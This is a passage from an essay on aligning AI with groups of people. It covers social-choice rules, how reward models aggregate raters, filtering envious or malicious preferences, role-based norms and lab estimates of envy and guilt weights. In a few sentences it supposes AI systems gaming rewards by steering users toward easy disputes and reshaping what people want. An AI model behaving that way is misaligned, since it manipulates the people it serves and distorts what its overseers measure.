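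Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters at random, as citizens' assemblies choose their members, or letting the people affected elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Others would have to speak for small children and animals.

Statistical corrections can help with part of the problem. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, observe that demographic skews in preference data pass into the reward model and then the language model. Their method constrains training so that the reward model predicts preferences about equally well across demographic groups. This can reduce bias against a group that appears in the data, but it can't supply the judgments of people who weren't asked.

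### How much people care

Raters usually say which of two responses they prefer, but not how strongly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between two camps with strong preferences, because both divide evenly. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The comparisons split evenly, and both responses have an average value of 2. A rule that multiplies people's utilities would rank the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, but it needs information that the comparisons don't contain. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover that information.

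In the standard model of noisy choices, η measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. When η is high, any method that learns from one comparison per person can, in the worst case, achieve only about 2/η of the best possible average utility. If η is 20, that is a tenth. The worst case gets worse as choices become more consistent, because someone who always picks the response they value more reveals nothing about how much more they value it.

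Ratings from 0 to 10 raise a different problem, because one person's 8 may be another's 5. The worst-case result above avoids this by assuming that everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1, which caps each person's influence at the same level. This assumption is mathematically convenient, but it is also a moral choice. Without the cap, adding up Fehr-Schmidt utilities would give extra influence to anyone with a large envy weight.

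Raters can also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3, so honest ratings average 5. By reporting 0 instead, the third person lowers the average to 4, closer to what he wants. The median stays at 6 whatever he reports, so using the median removes his reason to lie, but it also ignores how strongly he objects.

### How to combine judgments that conflict

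Even when people answer honestly and on a common scale, the rule for combining their answers can decide the outcome. Suppose an agent must choose one of three plans for Ann, Ben and Carla, and each votes for the plan that pays them most.

| Plan | Ann | Ben | Carla | Average | Votes | Lowest payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $28 | $4 | $4 | **$12** | 1 | $4 |
| 2 | $3 | $12 | $12 | $9 | **2** | $3 |
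| 3 | $7 | $7 | $7 | $7 | 0 | **$7** |

Averaging selects plan 1, a majority vote selects plan 2, and protecting the worst-off selects plan 3. Each choice has an obvious drawback. Plan 1 has the highest average because Ann gets nearly everything. Compared with plan 1, plan 2 costs Ann $25 so that Ben and Carla can gain $8 each. Plan 3 gives up $15 of plan 1's total to raise the lowest payoff by $3.

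The wording of the question also matters. Ben and Carla vote for plan 2 when the agent asks which plan they want, but they might choose plan 3 if it asked which plan was fairest.

The same votes can produce different winners under different counting methods. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options, A, B and C. A wins when the option with the fewest first places is eliminated and the votes are recounted. C wins under Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second. B wins under a third method, which compares the options in pairs and discards the narrowest victory when the results form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator.

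A critic could conclude that "what the population judges fair" has no definite meaning, so designers should stop pretending to aim at it. The usual reply is that any deployed system combines people's judgments somehow, whether or not its developers chose a method. Language models commonly learn from a reward model, which gives each response a score r fitted to many raters' comparisons. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the best fit satisfies

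$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\right]$$

The left side is the share of comparisons that response y wins against a randomly drawn alternative z. The right side is the share that the scores predict, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The right side rises with r(y), so the scores rank responses exactly by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues point out that this rule favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

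Adding near-copies of an option can also change the result of a Borda count, which matters because language models produce endless paraphrases of the same answer. In practice, a reward model cannot score every response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that it can then rank one response below another even though every rater preferred the first.

The reply answers anyone who hopes to avoid choosing a rule. It doesn't show that a population's judgments make a better target than a textbook function, since a designer who applies such a function to a whole group, for instance by adding up everyone's utility, has also chosen a rule. How much people gain from being asked depends on whether they can see how their answers count. Conitzer and colleagues propose that several people rank the same responses and that developers combine the rankings by a stated rule before training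 begins. Halpern and colleagues also discuss methods that preserve some disagreement by giving different answers in proportions derived from the votes. That may suit a question of opinion, but Ann, Ben and Carla can carry out only one plan. Somebody still has to choose the rule, and a vote on it would need its own rule. All of these methods also use people's judgments unfiltered, including any based on malice or envy.

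## Restricting which preferences count, or replacing them with norms

A population's judgments can include contempt for some of its own members, and a method that counts every answer lets that contempt influence the decision. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which most citizens dislike a small minority so much that merely knowing it is there upsets them. Suppose that expelling ten people would lower each one's welfare by 1,000 units and raise each hostile citizen's welfare by one unit. If a society simply adds up welfare, the expulsion is justified when there are more than 10,000 hostile citizens.

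One response is to keep preferences as the target but exclude some of them, which the political theorist Robert Goodin called "laundering preferences". A more radical response is to have an AI system follow norms that suit its role instead of using preferences as the target.

Both responses concern the standard for judging outcomes. People still have the preferences that the standard excludes, so an agent that disregards spite when judging outcomes still needs to include it in its model of people, or it will fail to predict what spiteful people will do.

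### Removing malice and envy

The economist John Harsanyi defended a filter of this kind in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Harsanyi was a utilitarian who measured the good of society by how well it satisfies people's preferences. He thought only a person's own preferences can ultimately settle what is good for that person. But he would count only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm.

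Correcting mistakes doesn't get rid of malice, since a sadist may still enjoy cruelty when calm and well informed. Harsanyi therefore gave no weight to preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our duties to others come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. In his view, a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but the spiteful part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

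If a designer judges outcomes by Fehr-Schmidt utilities, Harsanyi's filter sets the envy weight α to zero. For example, if one person has four dollars and another has ten, the first person's utility is 1 when α is 0.5 and 4 after the filter. The filter keeps the guilt weight β, because disliking one's own advantage is not antisocial.

The filter depends on motives, and α can reflect an objection to unfair treatment as well as envy. Deleting α could therefore discard a legitimate complaint. Harsanyi had no general test for telling the two apart. He wrote in a footnote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion.

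Some utilitarians see no need for a filter. R. M. Hare argued that cruel pleasures would outweigh the victims' suffering only in fantastic cases, and that our moral intuitions did not develop to handle such cases. Chang replies that large numbers can make up for weak feelings, as they do in the expulsion example. Prejudice could also tip an ordinary close decision about segregation or immigration. Giving hostile preferences less weight isn't enough, because large numbers can make up for that too. Counting them at a tenth of their strength would only raise the number of hostile citizens needed in the expulsion example from about 10,000 to about 100,000.

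A filter means giving up the idea that only the amount of utility matters. Amartya Sen imagined two societies in which a poorer person gains utility and a richer person loses it, by the same amounts in both. In one, the government has taxed the richer person to help the poorer. In the other, it has let the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Anyone who prefers the first society must therefore look at where the utility comes from.

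### Preferences about other people's shares

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider filter in 1977. He distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might support the policy because it improves his chances, which is a personal preference. He might also support it because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only the personal preference. Since the applicant's self-interest still counts, the filter doesn't guarantee a fair result by itself.

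Dworkin's filter also excludes preferences based on affection for other people. He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because a person's chances then depend partly on how much other people like them.

Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, which would be worth 4 to Ann and 7 to Ben. Ann's friends Carla and Dan each care half as much about her welfare as she does, so each adds 2 to her side. Ann gets the medicine by 8 to 7, although Ben needs it more. If vⱼ is person j's welfare and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives it, the total is

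$$\sum_j \Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\Big)\, v_j$$

Ann's welfare has a weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and Ben's has a weight of 1. If everyone cared equally about everyone else, all the weights would rise equally and Ben would win. Altruism distorts the total only when some people receive more of it than others.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng drew a similar conclusion in 1999. He wanted social evaluation to ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, because including it leads to "double or rather multiple counting". A rule that counts each person's welfare once gives the medicine to Ben if Carla and Dan merely want Ann to have it. But if they would each lose 2 units of welfare to grief when Ann goes without, that loss counts as part of their own welfare, and the rule gives the medicine to Ann instead. Dworkin's filter would ignore the grief to the extent that it comes from a wish about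 Ann's share.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Carla has one set of wishes, and that ignoring some of them looks more like undercounting her than like preventing Ann from being counted twice. Chang agrees that in using the phrase, Dworkin assumes what he should prove, because Carla's wish is an illegitimate second vote only if we have already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that the phrase was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it".

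Dworkin's fuller argument is about a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, but the Nazi's preference rests on the theory that Jews' preferences deserve less. Dworkin thought utilitarians contradict themselves if they stay neutral towards that theory, because it implies that utilitarianism is false.

According to Chang, a utilitarian can without contradiction believe that a political theory is false and still count the satisfaction people get from seeing it put into practice. But this utilitarian would then hurt some people to satisfy views that he himself rejects. Dworkin's argument also has the wrong scope. It would exclude preferences based on any rival theory, including egalitarian ones, but it wouldn't exclude the preferences of Carla, who likes Ann and has no theory.

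Chang therefore bases the filter on equal concern for everyone. An impartial observer with this commitment would not act on interests that favour some people over others. Goodin similarly thought that deciding to add up everyone's preferences limits which preferences can be included. The disagreement with Hart is about why we add up preferences. The filter defeats the purpose if the aim is to give people what they want, but helps if the aim is to treat them as equals.

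Even people who accept the aim may find the filter hard to apply. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* entry notes that critics doubt there is a clear line between personal and external preferences. A father who wants his daughter to be healthy has a wish about both her and his own life as a parent. If "what he gets" includes the satisfaction of such wishes, every external preference becomes a personal one.

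### Penalising inequality twice

A designer can also count fairness twice, by modelling people with Fehr-Schmidt utilities, which already fall when payoffs are unequal, and then combining those utilities using a social welfare function that also penalises inequality.

Suppose one person has ten dollars and another has six, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The richer person's utility is 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 9, and the poorer person's is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. One simple way to favour equality is to multiply people's scores instead of adding them. For each rule, the table shows the equal division that scores the same as ten and six, and how much of the sixteen dollars would be lost in moving to it.

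| Rule | Equally good division | Money given up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add payoffs | $8.00 each | $0 |
| Multiply payoffs | $7.75 each | $0.51 |
| Add Fehr-Schmidt utilities | $6.50 each | $3.00 |
| Multiply Fehr-Schmidt utilities | $6.00 each | $4.00 |

With both penalties, the designer would give up a quarter of the money, more than under either penalty alone. Whether this is a mistake depends on what α and β represent. If being behind distresses the poorer person, she is worse off than her six dollars suggest, and a rule that protects the worse-off should account for that. If the weights represent people's belief that equal shares are right, the multiplication already accounts for that belief, and including it in the utilities counts it twice. Choices in a laboratory game fit both interpretations.

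Harsanyi's filter would reduce the overlap by removing α. Dworkin's would also remove β, leaving the designer with payoffs and a single explicit penalty for inequality. The trade-off would then be easier to examine, though someone would still have to justify the size of the penalty.

### What happens to altruism and justice

A filter wide enough to remove contempt and favouritism also removes some of the best human motives. Chang considers an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more. Dworkin would not count her preference, because it depends on a view about other people's shares. A planner who followed Dworkin would see her simple life as a loss and have a reason to make her consume more. By the same logic, the planner would discourage recycling, counting the time people spend on it but not the satisfaction they get from it. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell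 argued that, under Dworkin's theory, an opera singer who performs because she enjoys pleasing her audience should not be allowed to sing.

Chang proposes counting moral and altruistic preferences when they concern how a person lives her own life, but not when they concern how others should live. The recycler's satisfaction in her own effort would count, but her wish to make her neighbours recycle would not. On this view, if Ann feels guilty about having more than Ben, her guilt is a reason to let her give him money, but not to take money from Carla.

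Without some change of this kind, laundering can stop a gift that everybody wants. Suppose Ann has ten dollars, Ben has nothing, and Ann's guilt weight is 0.6. A transfer costs a dollar in fees and leaves them with $4.50 each. Ann's utility rises from 4 to 4.5, and Ben gains too. But a planner that deletes the guilt and adds up the money forbids the transfer, because the total falls from ten dollars to nine.

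This breaks the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it. Chang would give that principle priority and apply his fairness rules only when people's preferences conflict. He accepts that the resulting welfare functions violate some mathematical conditions that theorists often impose.

A preference based on a sincere sense of justice is harder to include. Suppose Carla barely knows either patient and thinks Ben should have the medicine because he is sicker. Her preference is about other people's shares, so it adds nothing to Ben's side. Chang could answer that Ben doesn't need her support, because a rule based on equal concern already gives his greater need its full weight. Carla can still argue for that rule, but the strength of her feeling doesn't change the total.

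Excluding preferences about what other people get creates a problem for methods that ask a population what is fair, because almost every answer is such a preference. A designer who treats the answers as wants and applies this filter will have very little left. The designer can keep the answers by treating them as evidence about which rule is right, but a majority can be wrong about fairness in a way that it can't be wrong about what it wants.

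### Fair rankings when people care about each other's shares

Economists have studied how much information a fair ranking of outcomes requires about people's feelings towards others. One group of theorems concerns rankings that must favour equality of resources and respect every unanimous preference. Some rankings meet both requirements while ignoring the other-regarding part of people's preferences entirely. These rankings are based on what each person has, and give priority to the worst-off.

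The result relies on two main assumptions: nobody is ever pleased when others get more, and destroying resources always makes at least one person worse off. The reasoning is short when money is the only good. Suppose that everyone prefers plan X to plan Y, although some people get less money under X. If X is changed so that everyone who gained gets only what they had under Y, the losers like the new plan at least as much as X, because other people's gains never please them. The gainers are no worse off than under Y, because they have the same money and others have less. The new plan therefore contains less money than Y but makes nobody worse off, which the second assumption rules out.

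So if everyone prefers X, nobody can have less money under X. A ranking based only on each person's own money will then agree with the unanimous preference, even if people envy one another. Laundering envy is safe in this sense, but the proof does not extend to altruists, as Ann's gift to Ben shows. She prefers to make the gift because it leaves Ben with more, even though it leaves her with less.

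The conclusion also depends on what the ranking is meant to equalise. Some rankings that aim for equal resources can ignore people's feelings about others. But if the aim moves far enough from resources towards how people judge their own situations, a ranking that satisfies both equality and efficiency has to use those feelings.

One way to use social preferences is to find, for each person, the income that would leave them as well off as they are now if everyone had it. The ranking then gives full priority to the person with the lowest such income. Suppose Ben and Carla each have eight dollars while the others average twelve. Carla doesn't mind having less, so her figure is eight. Ben loses half a dollar's worth of utility for each dollar he falls below the others' average, so his figure is 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6. Ben therefore gets priority, although he and Carla have the same amount of money.

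The ranking favours Ben, which may be right if he is suffering from an injustice. If he is merely envious, it favours him for a trait that Harsanyi would have ignored. A designer can use the mathematics to work out the consequences of each choice, but not to decide whether Ben's complaint is legitimate.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are not a suitable target, however much they are cleaned. They see preferences as products of people's values and reasons, and so as useful evidence about those values. They criticise four common assumptions, which they collectively call preferentism.

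One assumption is that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. Such a function records that someone prefers one option to another but not why, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation. A single utility number also can't represent gaps in someone's preferences. For example, a person choosing between a democracy where she may be very poor and a secure country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equal. A reward based only on the current situation also can't express the value of keeping a promise unless the description of that situation includes the promise. Hughes and colleagues dealt with a simpler version of this problem by giving their apple-gathering agents running scores.

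Preferentism also assumes that a rational agent, human or artificial, must maximise expected utility. The usual argument is that others can exploit anyone who doesn't. For example, an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but can't compare either with B might trade A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than it began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, so gaps in its preferences need not be irrational.

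They add that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. A spiteful agent can satisfy its axioms as well as a kind one. A maximiser that works across many tasks may also have an incentive to manipulate which task it faces. For example, an assistant that earns reward for each dispute it settles fairly could earn more by steering its users towards easy disputes.

The idea that an AI serves a person by satisfying her preferences is problematic because preferences change with context, and people who live under oppression may stop wanting what they can't have. Many preferences are also social, such as a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's wish to uphold equality. Designers can model these with utility functions that include other people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as only a partial solution because it doesn't show which social influences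 on a person's preferences are good ones, a limitation it shares with preference laundering.

The last assumption is that an AI serving many people should maximise their combined preferences. Its main theoretical support comes from Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that if every person and the decision-maker satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the decision-maker respects unanimous preferences, then the decision-maker's utility must be a weighted sum:

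$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and choosing them means comparing one person's gains with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such comparisons need a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. They also think that nobody could compute the best plan for all of humanity, and that no AI developer has an incentive to build a system that treats everyone impartially. Trying to build one would concentrate enormous power among a few people.

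Survey answers may not measure welfare or rightness. Most users might say that they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto.

### Norms for a role

They propose instead to align each system with standards that fit its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It gives her considered values priority over a passing request, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

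Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When companies train a language model on human feedback, they usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. The raters are then judging the answer by a standard, and may not be saying what they want for themselves.

Role norms handle malice differently from laundering. Suppose an angry user asks an assistant for help ruining a colleague. Under laundering, the assistant disregards the user's malice and compares the preferences that remain on each side. An assistant with a suitable role norm tries to calm the user down or refuses, without needing to add up preferences.

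Social preference formulas could still serve as rewards in some cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For example, a tool that assigns hospital shifts might use a penalty for inequality if the staff had accepted it as the standard for that task. Their acceptance would justify the formula, whether or not it described how envious or guilty they felt.

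The people affected would negotiate the norms for each kind of system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a contractualist approach, after the philosophical tradition that bases morality on agreement. They expect it to work with largely self-interested developers, because each can gain from rules that prevent conflict. A short list of constraints is also easier for a machine to learn than everyone's preferences, and easier for the public to discuss.

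### How much agreement norms need

People disagree about norms too, so the approach needs a way to tell whether they agree enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this problem is less serious than it looks. They argue that people who disagree can use different systems when those systems hardly affect outsiders, and they hope that everyone will at least negotiate minimum safety standards for systems that could do serious harm. They also expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a single scale for ranking every possible outcome.

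This is plausible for rules such as a ban on helping to commit murder, but less so for dividing a fixed sum of money, as in the dictator game, where one person's gain is another's loss.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But predicting a negotiation requires information about what each person wants. The three earlier plans for Ann, Ben and Carla pay them 28, 4 and 4 dollars; 3, 12 and 12 dollars; or 7 dollars each. A standard bargaining model by the mathematician John Nash selects the plan with the largest product of gains over what each person would have if the talks failed. If failure would leave everyone with nothing, the products are 448, 432 and 343, so the model selects the first plan. If everyone would still have two dollars, the products are 104, 100 and 125, so it selects the equal plan.

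The designer therefore needs to know the payoffs and choose a fair starting point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss making an agreement fair either by starting from a fair bargaining position or by basing it on reasons that nobody can reasonably reject. They lean towards the second but don't develop it in detail. In the copyright case, readers and authors may well disagree about whose objection is reasonable.

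Agreement, like preferences, can be a product of oppression. People can learn to accept a norm that gives them less than they deserve, just as they can learn to want less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves note that many social norms are oppressive. A norm-based system therefore needs its own way to distinguish fair agreements from submission.

Later papers have done more to extend the criticism of preferences than to solve this problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that laundering preferences always requires moral concepts from outside them, which fits Harsanyi's difficulty in defining an antisocial preference. It proposes "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons as well as their rankings. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that training on human feedback treats a deep moral commitment the same way as a superficial liking. *Positive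 Alignment* (2026) accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences.

*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further and argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies towards dysfunction. It calls for every AI system to meet a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and competence, whatever people's preferences are. But it defends this standard as what people would want from AI on reflection, so the argument still depends on a claim about preferences. This defence is close to Harsanyi's appeal to informed and careful preferences.

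Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that common training methods fix the target when developers collect the data, so a deployed model keeps following the norms of that time. Updating the model would help, but *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that people partly form their preferences while they interact with AI. A system can therefore satisfy people by changing what they want. It could get people to accept a norm in the same way, so a survey showing that they accept it would not be enough without a check on how they came to do so.

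## How well the models describe people

A designer who replaces preferences with negotiated norms still needs an accurate model of people to predict how they will act under those norms, and one who filters out envy needs it to know how much envy people have. Economists have fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to laboratory choices for more than twenty years, so there is plenty of evidence on how well it describes them.

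### The average weights

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles, counting the more precise ones more heavily. The mean envy weight α was 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The mean guilt weight β was 0.331, with a 95 percent interval from 0.266 to 0.396.

A person with these average weights would pay up to 49 cents to give the other person a dollar when she is ahead, and up to 32 cents to take a dollar away when she is behind. Nunnari and Pozzi put the second figure at 87 cents because they divide α by 1 − α. The correct divisor is 1 + α, since each cent she spends also puts her further behind.

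In the ultimatum game, this average person rejects offers below about 24 percent (19 to 28 percent, given the uncertainty about α), which is close to what real responders do. In the dictator game, she gives nothing because her β is below 0.5. This prediction is wrong about people as a group, since Fehr and Charness report that dictators typically give about 20 percent of the money.

The average β is misleading because a small difference in β can produce a large difference in behaviour under the formula. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30 percent of people had a β of 0, 30 percent had 0.25 and 40 percent had 0.6. The mean is 0.315, close to the figure from the meta-analysis, and a dictator with that β gives nothing. But in the assumed population, 40 percent of dictators give half and the rest give nothing, so the average gift is 20 percent, as in real experiments.

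The same thing happens with envy. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people had an α of 0, 30 percent had 0.5, 30 percent had 1 and 10 percent had 4, which gives a mean of 0.85. A responder with the mean weight would reject an offer of 30 percent, but 60 percent of this population would accept it. Nobody in the population has the mean value of either weight. A designer who models people by their average weights can therefore be wrong about both most individuals and the group as a whole.

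### How much the estimates vary

The estimates vary widely. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, meaning no dislike of being behind, and the median was only 0.12. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, but α was larger in only 57 of the 140 cases with estimates of both. The two weights were also uncorrelated. Sampling error accounts for almost none of the variation in α. About 58 percent of the variation is between studies, and 42 percent is between estimates within the same study.

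The results depend heavily on the task. Some experiments use games in which each player's earnings depend on what the other does, and others let one person choose between fixed divisions of money. The table shows the average weights for each type of experiment and the lowest ultimatum offer that someone with those weights would accept. It also includes the weights that worked best for the simulated apple gatherers in Hughes and colleagues' study.

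| Source of the weights | α | β | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All estimates | 0.47 | 0.33 | 24% |
| Games between players | 0.83 | 0.23 | 31% |
| Choices by one person | 0.24 | 0.37 | 16% |
| Tuned for apple gatherers | 5 | 0.05 | 45% |

Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people in games tend to see each other as opponents, which strengthens envy and weakens guilt. The higher envy estimate (α) in games may also reflect a wish to punish unfair treatment. Either way, a designer who uses an estimate from an ultimatum game to model someone dividing money alone will probably overestimate that person's envy.

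The effect of the subject pool was less clear. The average β was 0.48 in Southern Europe but 0.28 in Northern Europe and the United States. Only six studies came from Southern Europe, and they also differed from the others in ways besides location. Students and other adults had similar average weights, but about three quarters of the studies used only students, so this comparison could easily miss a difference.

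Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence that researchers had held back unwelcome results. But a standard correction for that possibility lowers α (the dislike of being behind) to 0.34 and raises β (the dislike of being ahead) to 0.40, which makes β the larger of the two. The evidence that people dislike inequality on average is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they dislike being behind more than being ahead.

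### Human weights and tuned weights

The apple gatherers' envy weight (α) of 5 is almost eleven times the human mean, and their guilt weight is less than a sixth of it. The agents' envy weight is a hundred times their guilt weight, while people's average weights for the two are similar. The agents' α is also higher than any of the 145 human estimates. This is partly because researchers who use ultimatum games often assign an α of 4.5 to anyone who rejects every offer below an even split.

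The agents' weights for envy and guilt aren't directly comparable with people's, because the agents' running scores multiply both penalties equally. In the earlier example, this raised the guilt penalty to about 1.7 points per apple, far above the human average and above the limit of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt considered plausible. The ratio of envy to guilt stays at a hundred to one.

Hughes and colleagues took the form of the function from research on people but chose its weights by searching for values that worked. The agents' success is therefore not evidence that human weights would produce cooperation, and a better estimate of human envy wouldn't show that the agents' weights were wrong.

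### Different types of people

The most secure finding is Fehr and Charness's conclusion that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference.

It is less clear how many people have each kind. A test developed by the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer asks people to choose repeatedly between an equal division of money and an unequal one. The unequal division puts the chooser ahead in some questions and behind in others, and the cost of choosing equality varies. The answers show whether she values the other person's money positively or negatively in each position. The table gives the ranges that Fehr and Charness report from five student samples and four samples of the wider population.

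| Type | Students | Wider population |
|---|---:|---:|
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |

A designer who relied on student data would expect too many selfish people and far too few who dislike inequality. National samples also differ. The test classified 65 percent of Germans as inequality-averse, 42 percent of Americans and 23 percent of Danes. When researchers let an algorithm group people by their choices instead of defining the types in advance, 37 percent of a different Danish sample fell into the inequality-averse group. Spiteful people were too few and too varied to form their own group.

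More detailed models reveal further differences. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had students choose between pairs of payoffs and predict one another's choices. They compared 476 utility functions, and the best one had seven parameters, with separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt. Altruism was largely independent of how people felt about being ahead or behind, so someone could want to beat others and still wish them well. About 27 percent of participants had a negative altruism weight, meaning they preferred others to get less.

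That figure is much higher than the share of spiteful people in the other samples, and it is weak evidence about the public. The main experiment had only 73 participants, all unpaid undergraduates, so hurting someone in the game cost them no money. Still, the seven-parameter function fit better, which is a reason to doubt that two weights capture all the motives that matter.

### Merit and luck

In most of these experiments, the money comes from the experimenter and nobody has earned it, so equal shares are an obvious standard of fairness. When people have earned the money, they disagree about what is fair.

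Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2007) in which people invested money, and chance decided whether each person's investment doubled or quadrupled. Pairs then pooled their returns, and each person proposed a division. Suppose Ann invests 100 and gets back 400, while Ben invests 50 and gets back 100. A strict egalitarian gives each of them 250. A liberal egalitarian rewards their investments but not their luck, so Ann gets 333 and Ben 167. A libertarian lets them keep what they produced, 400 and 100. A Fehr-Schmidt player with a high β gives Ann 275 and Ben 225, because each then makes a profit of 175.

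Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5 percent of their participants were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. In a later study of Norwegian and German students, the shares were 22.5, 42.5 and 35 percent.

If Ann keeps 400, a researcher who fits the Fehr-Schmidt function to her choice will conclude that she feels little guilt. But she may care a great deal about fairness and believe that people should keep what they produce. In that case, she would let Ben keep 400 if their investments and luck were swapped. A selfish person would not, so the fitted weights would predict her behaviour badly.

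Many people who fit the inequality-averse type also care about merit. In one study that Fehr and Charness discuss, about 60 percent of them took performance into account, for instance by giving more to whoever had performed better, and the other 40 percent always divided equally. Among altruists, 70 percent considered performance. Selfish people ignored performance when their own money was at stake.

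How much merit matters to people also depends on where they live. Almås and colleagues asked about 65,800 people in 60 countries to divide six dollars between two workers, one of whom had initially received all of it. If that worker had earned the money by performing better, participants accepted more inequality than if he had won it in a lottery, by an average of 26 points on an index from 0 to 100. The difference was 50 to 60 points in countries such as Canada and Portugal, but close to zero in India and China, where participants also left large inequalities that were due to luck. Participants had no money of their own at stake, so the study measured their views about fairness, not how far they would act on them.

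People who want to reward merit often judge it superficially. Several studies found that most participants rewarded a worker's actual performance and disregarded credible evidence that the worker would have done much better with equal opportunities. An AI trained to match their choices would learn to disregard such evidence too.

### Intentions and self-image

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) ran an ultimatum experiment similar to Dean's thought experiment about a proposer who can offer at most two dollars out of ten. Proposers could keep eight units and offer two. When the alternative was an even split, 44 percent of responders rejected this offer, compared with only 18 percent when the proposer had no other option.

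Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, a responder rejects an offer of two units out of ten if her α is above one third. By that threshold, 44 percent of people seem to have an α that high in one version of the game, but only 18 percent in the other. Intentions don't explain every rejection, though, since some people still rejected an offer that the proposer couldn't avoid making. A study of a representative Dutch sample found that inequality tended to matter more than intentions.

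People respond more reliably to unkindness than to kindness. In a field experiment by Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2013), workers who unexpectedly received 10 euros an hour instead of 15 produced 21 percent less, while those who unexpectedly received 20 produced about as much as those who got 15. A designer who measured people's reactions to bad treatment could therefore overestimate how much they would give back after good treatment.

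People's choices can also depend on what they allow themselves to know. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let participants choose either six units for themselves and one for another person, or five for each. When participants could see all the payoffs, 74 percent chose the equal split. In another version, they saw their own payoffs but had to click to see the other person's. Clicking was free, but only half of those with the same payoffs as in the first version clicked, and only 37.5 percent of this group chose the equal split.

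One explanation is that people want to see themselves as fair and avoid information that would make this harder. But Exley and Kessler (2023) found that people also avoided the information when dividing money between two strangers, with no money of their own at stake. Depending on the study, removing self-interest reduced avoidance by only 14 to 34 percent. Much of the avoidance had other causes, such as inattention or reluctance to trade off one person's money against another's. Whatever the cause, a guilt weight estimated from fully informed choices would predict too much sharing when people can choose not to know.

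### The same person in different games

A model could describe a population correctly and still assign the wrong preferences to individuals. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, tested this by having the same people play four games. They calculated each person's α from the ultimatum offers that person would accept. To find β, they asked each person to choose either £20 for themselves and nothing for another person, or an equal payment for both, with the size of the equal payment varying. They then used the α and β of 61 people to predict other choices.

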